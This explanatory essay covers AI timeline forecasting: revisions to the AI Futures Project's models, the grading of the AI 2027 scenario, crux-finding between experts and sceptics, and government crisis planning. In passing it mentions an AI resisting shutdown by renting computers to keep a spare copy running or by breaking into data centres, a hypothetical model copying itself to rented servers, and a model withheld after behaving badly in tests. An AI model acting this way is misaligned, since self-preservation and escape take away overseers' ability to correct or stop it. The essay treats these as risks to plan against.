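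4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, wherever it starts. A Reddit user changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecasters treated the 10% as exact, even though it determined much of the result.

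The group thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward and corrected several mistakes. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the corrections that titotal and another critic prompted moved the median of one of the model's two methods from August 2027 to November 2029. They also cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The group still defended using intuition where it had no data, and argued that publishing a flawed model lets other people improve it. The episode supports that argument, since titotal could not have found the faulty curve if Lifland had kept it in his head. For the same reason, nobody else can correct an adjustment that a forecaster doesn't explain.

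In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its first milestone was slightly easier, an automated coder that could replace a company's whole coding staff. Lifland moved the model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors and for the chance that a shortage of training data would slow progress. He was glad he had made a similar adjustment before, from December 2028 to 2030, because the later date now looked better to him.

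Lifland adjusted another of the model's results in the opposite direction. The model gave a 43% chance that AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence in under three years. He raised this to 60% because the model left out the ways AI could speed up chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. He still thought unknown errors were more likely to mean slower progress, but he gave more weight to the omissions he could name. Adjusting each result separately is better than applying one discount to everything, because a missing factor can delay one event and hasten another.

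Forecasters at FutureSearch adapted the group's original model in 2025 and moved the date for superhuman coders back to 2032. They expected research bottlenecks, companies' commercial priorities and government intervention to slow development. In April 2026 FutureSearch's forecaster changed the date to 2031, because the obstacles seemed real but might not slow development much. Naming the obstacles made it possible to explain the change. But the forecast doesn't show how many years each obstacle adds, so a reader who expects no government intervention can't tell how much to subtract.

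### Grading a scenario as it unfolds

The AI Futures Project also writes a detailed scenario, waits, and checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, it estimates how fast they are moving compared with the scenario and shifts the remaining dates.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, reaches superintelligence around the end of 2027, about 33 months later. At 65% of that pace, reaching superintelligence would take about 51 months, until mid-2029.

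The 65% depended on how the group combined its 15 numerical predictions. Seven were about computing power, so the group averaged by category to stop them dominating the result. A plain average of all 15 would have been 75%. The time horizon grew at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on whether the grader used the correct curve or the one the group had originally published, which contained an error. Some predictions were close, such as $18 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue, which reached about $20 billion. Others were well off, such as a score of 85% on a coding test by mid-2025, when the best model scored 74.5%.

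By August, the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). At those speeds, superintelligence would arrive between about May 2028 and March 2029.

The scenario did worse on how people would react. Its biggest numerical error was predicting much more public attention to AI than a survey found, though the group wondered whether it had chosen a good measure. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects and make computing power a national priority by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this. An estimate of existential risk depends on such reactions as well as on AI's abilities, so a good grade for pace is little evidence for or against the darker ending.

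### When the errors went the other way

In August 2026 the three forecasters gave these dates for an automated coder, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

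Their medians are about two years apart, but their 90% dates are 40 years apart. Anyone who saw only the medians would miss most of the disagreement.

The group had reached these dates by separately extending trends in time horizons, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up engineers. The three methods produced similar results, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. Lifland and Halstead still moved their forecasts later to allow for unknown errors. Halstead, for example, cut the model's chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

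Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They now expected a superhuman AI researcher, good enough to make human researchers unnecessary, to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development.

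That is a harder milestone than an automated coder. If the new forecast is right, Lifland's date of mid-2032 was about five years too late, and the original model's December 2028 was closer than the 2030 he replaced it with. The agreement between the three methods also gave little protection against error, because the same people had chosen the settings for all three and fed the results into the same model. One mistaken assumption could affect every answer.

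Other forecasters had made similar mistakes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

The new forecast may also leave out something important. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR did not rule out a large increase in the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power, so such an increase could explain much of the acceleration. Tadepalli also cites an OpenAI survey in which the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep using the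 latest AI. From this, he calculates that AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast, far less than the 12 times that some Anthropic staff reported in informal polls. A machine that excels at AI research might also lack the data to master other fields.

One of the group's methods in November was to keep only the simulation runs that matched METR's estimate. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. This is reasonable if the model is basically right, but such a surprising result is also evidence that it isn't. Suppose a forecaster had a 10% suspicion that the model's structure was badly wrong, and thought a wrong structure would make this result 30% likely, compared with 4% for a sound one. The suspicion should then rise to:

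(0.1 × 30%) ÷ (0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 4%) ≈ 45%

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause in both the model's settings and its structure, but reached no firm conclusion.

Unknown errors are a reason to widen a forecast's range. But since 2025, the claim that events usually happen more slowly than models predict has been a poor reason to shift a forecast's central estimate.

### Forecasting on a stated condition

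Until August 2026, the group had not made clear whether its forecast dates allowed for political and other non-technical slowdowns. Some of its published material implied that they did, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about this, and some were assuming the opposite. They then decided to forecast only what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

The condition makes disagreements easier to understand. If Lifland and Kokotajlo give different dates, they must disagree about the technology rather than about what Congress will do. Someone who expects an international treaty can accept their dates and still believe that powerful AI will arrive much later. FutureSearch's forecast of 2031 includes the possibility of government intervention, so it isn't directly comparable with Lifland's forecast of January 2030.

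To get a forecast of the actual world, a reader has to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how much difference it would make. Suppose the chance of an automated coder by the end of 2029 is 70% without a slowdown and 30% with one, and a slowdown is 40% likely. The overall chance is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%.

Even this is a little too high if fast progress causes the slowdown. Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast or a slow path. Without a slowdown, the chance of an automated coder by the end of 2029 is 90% on the fast path and 50% on the slow one, which still averages 70%. But governments are more likely to be alarmed on the fast path, so the chance of a slowdown is 60% there and 20% on the slow path. A slowdown again cuts the chance of an automated coder to 30% on either path. The overall chance is then 54% on the fast path and 46% on the slow one, which averages 50%.

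The reader would still have a date for a new ability but no forecast of catastrophe. A slowdown could also lower the chance that people lose control of systems with that ability, by giving researchers time to make them safer.

A condition can also be vague. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it behaved badly in tests. One could argue that AI was still advancing as fast as was technically feasible, since a model nobody trusts isn't finished, or that it wasn't, since the company chose caution over speed. And if governments impose a slowdown in 2027, nobody will be able to grade forecasts that assumed there wouldn't be one.

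### Looking for questions that would change people's minds

Forecasters can look for events that would settle their disagreements, which they call cruxes, instead of correcting a number. The Forecasting Research Institute searched for cruxes in the project mentioned earlier. Over eight weeks in 2023, 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, examined each other's arguments.

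The worried group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the other group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. In effect, these three added a reaction that their earlier forecasts had left out.

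To measure how useful a question was, the institute asked participants how likely the event was and what their forecast would be if it did or didn't happen. In its example, a worried participant starts with a forecast of 25% and considers an event with a 20% chance of happening by 2030. The forecast would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't.

A good question may do little to change a forecast. In this example, the event that would change the person's mind is unlikely, and the more likely result moves the forecast by less than five percentage points.

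The best question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR would find by 2030 that an AI system could act on its own in dangerous ways, such as by resisting shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would be expected to narrow a typical gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. One reader of the results pointed out that even this question was ambiguous, because "resisting shutdown" might mean renting computers from several companies so that a spare copy is always running, or breaking into secure data centres, which is much harder.

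Most of the disagreement was about matters that the questions for 2030 couldn't settle. The two groups differed over how soon AI would far surpass people, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced system, and how well society would respond. Their forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, with a median of 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the worried group.

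Another informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thought people would mostly treat such a change as a sign of new evidence. But if they all watch one another, a few people's change of mind could spread further than the evidence justifies.

Looking for cruxes is still worthwhile because it shows which part of a model each side relies on. But forecasters shouldn't expect one or two events before 2030 to bring the forecasts together.

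### Planning for several futures

If the forecasts won't converge in time, governments need plans that don't depend on any one of them being right. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that would be useful in almost any future, such as hiring people who can test advanced AI and setting up forums for countries to coordinate. Other policies depend on when powerful AI arrives, such as imposing strict safety rules soon if it is close, or waiting to see what happens to jobs if it is decades away.

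For policies that depend on timing, they suggest triggers, which are observable events that would make officials reconsider their assumptions. Examples include an AI system completing software projects that take people several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Each kind of policy needs its own evidence. Security officials should respond as soon as somebody demonstrates a dangerous ability, even if the model isn't on sale, but labour officials can wait for changes in jobs and wages if they have already set up unemployment support.

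Sarma and colleagues take seriously the argument that governments should assume the shortest timeline because being unprepared is worse than preparing too early. But they warn that this argument could justify almost any amount of spending. Badly designed rules can also protect large companies from competitors and hold back useful research, and these losses are hard to see because nobody can count inventions that never happened.

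Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, go further in avoiding predictions. They start with cases where planning for the most likely threat failed. Influenza topped the British government's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations didn't allow for a disease like COVID, which people could spread without having symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues ask what a government would have to be able to do in many different crises, instead of ranking threats. For example, if an unreleased AI model copied itself to rented computers today, who would notice, which agency would take charge, and could it legally order the computers' owner to switch them off?

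They collected 28 crisis scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each group they varied a few features, such as whether anybody intended the harm, so that the scenarios wouldn't all resemble the most familiar danger, as had happened in an American planning exercise where 12 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism. They then listed 65 things a government might need to do and asked whether each would help in a given scenario, whether officials could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how effective it would be and what harm it might cause.

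An official can search the results using different rules. A "no-regret" rule selects abilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire, while an insurance rule covers only the worst cases. In a pilot, the abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. If that result holds up, a government could begin with coordination before settling how likely each crisis is.

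The pilot is weak evidence, since it covered only 13 of the 65 abilities and at most two people rated each one. The method also still involves some judgement about likelihood. If every scenario counts equally, a planner who adds five more cyberattack scenarios to the list gives cyberattacks more weight.

Its most worrying result was that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated abilities at once. If each of the 12 independently has a 90% chance of being ready, the chance that all 12 are ready is 0.9¹², or about 28%. A forecaster who treats "the government responds" as one step may therefore greatly overestimate the chance that the response works.

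### Triggers that come too late

A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's April 2026 estimate that AI systems' time horizons were doubling every four months. At that rate, if a government needs 18 months to pass a law and hire inspectors, time horizons would grow about 23-fold (2^4.5) in the meantime. Officials worried about systems that can work alone for a year would have to start when systems can work alone for about two weeks.

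A trigger set that early would cause more false alarms, and people would argue about whether AI had really reached it. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues warn against responding to triggers automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, and no single achievement changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues also admit that many of the preparations they recommend wouldn't be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right. Mengesha and colleagues don't say when to build the abilities they identify, and they accept that this is a real limitation.

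Doing the slow work first makes triggers more useful. If the law has already passed and the inspectors are in place, a government might need only two months to act, during which the time horizon would grow by a factor of 1.4. But somebody also has to notice the warning. Adding the seven months that Anthropic took to discover the January 2026 break-in would bring the delay to nine months, and the time horizon would grow nearly fivefold.

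### A worked forecast

The following example shows how a forecaster could put these methods together. The figures are invented.

The forecaster begins by defining the event as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, caused by AI, by the end of 2050. The forecaster then states that the model covers only takeovers by AI systems and assumes that governments add no new restrictions, safety methods stay the same and developers keep their present pace. Under those conditions, the model gives a 10% risk.

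Next, the forecaster lists the known omissions, checks that the 10% estimate doesn't already allow for any of them, and judges how much each would raise or lower it.

| Missing from the model | Direction | Best guess | Lowest risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better safety methods | Down | × 0.7 | × 0.5 | × 0.9 |
| Government action | Either | × 0.9 | × 0.7 | × 1.1 |
| Faster racing between developers | Up | × 1.2 | × 1.0 | × 1.5 |
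| Gradual loss of human influence | Up | A separate 2% risk | A separate 0.5% risk | A separate 6% risk |

The first three change the risk of a takeover, which becomes 10% × 0.7 × 0.9 × 1.2 = 7.6%. The last is another route to catastrophe. If it is independent of takeover, the total risk of catastrophe is 1 − 0.924 × 0.98 = 9.4%. The corrections nearly cancel out, but the forecaster couldn't have known that without estimating them.

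The forecaster then sets a catch-all probability of 20% that the list omits something very important, and guesses that the risk in that case would be 15%. Correcting for model error gives a risk of 0.8 × 9.4% + 0.2 × 15% = 10.5%.

To get a range, the forecaster repeats the calculation with every low figure and then with every high one, letting the risk in the catch-all vary from 3% to 40%. The results are about 4% and 24%. The factors may well be related, since developers who race hard, for example, may also neglect safety. The extremes therefore deserve more attention than they would if the factors were unrelated, in which case all the low figures would be unlikely to be right at once.

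Finally, the forecaster says in advance what would change the estimate. Suppose independent tests by 2028 will show whether today's safety methods also work on much more capable systems, and the two results seem equally likely. If the methods work, the forecaster will lower the safety figure from 0.7 to 0.5, and the total risk will fall to 8.8%. If they don't, the figure will rise to 0.9 and the total to 12.2%. The two totals average 10.5%, which is the current estimate, so the forecaster has no reason to change it before the tests.

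A critic can now replace any figure and recalculate the total. A critic who expects governments to act decisively might use 0.5 for government action instead of 0.9, which lowers the total to 7.9%. Even a critic who is certain that governments will prevent every AI takeover would be left with 4.6%, because the gradual loss of influence and the catch-all remain. To get much lower, that critic would have to explain why those risks are small too.
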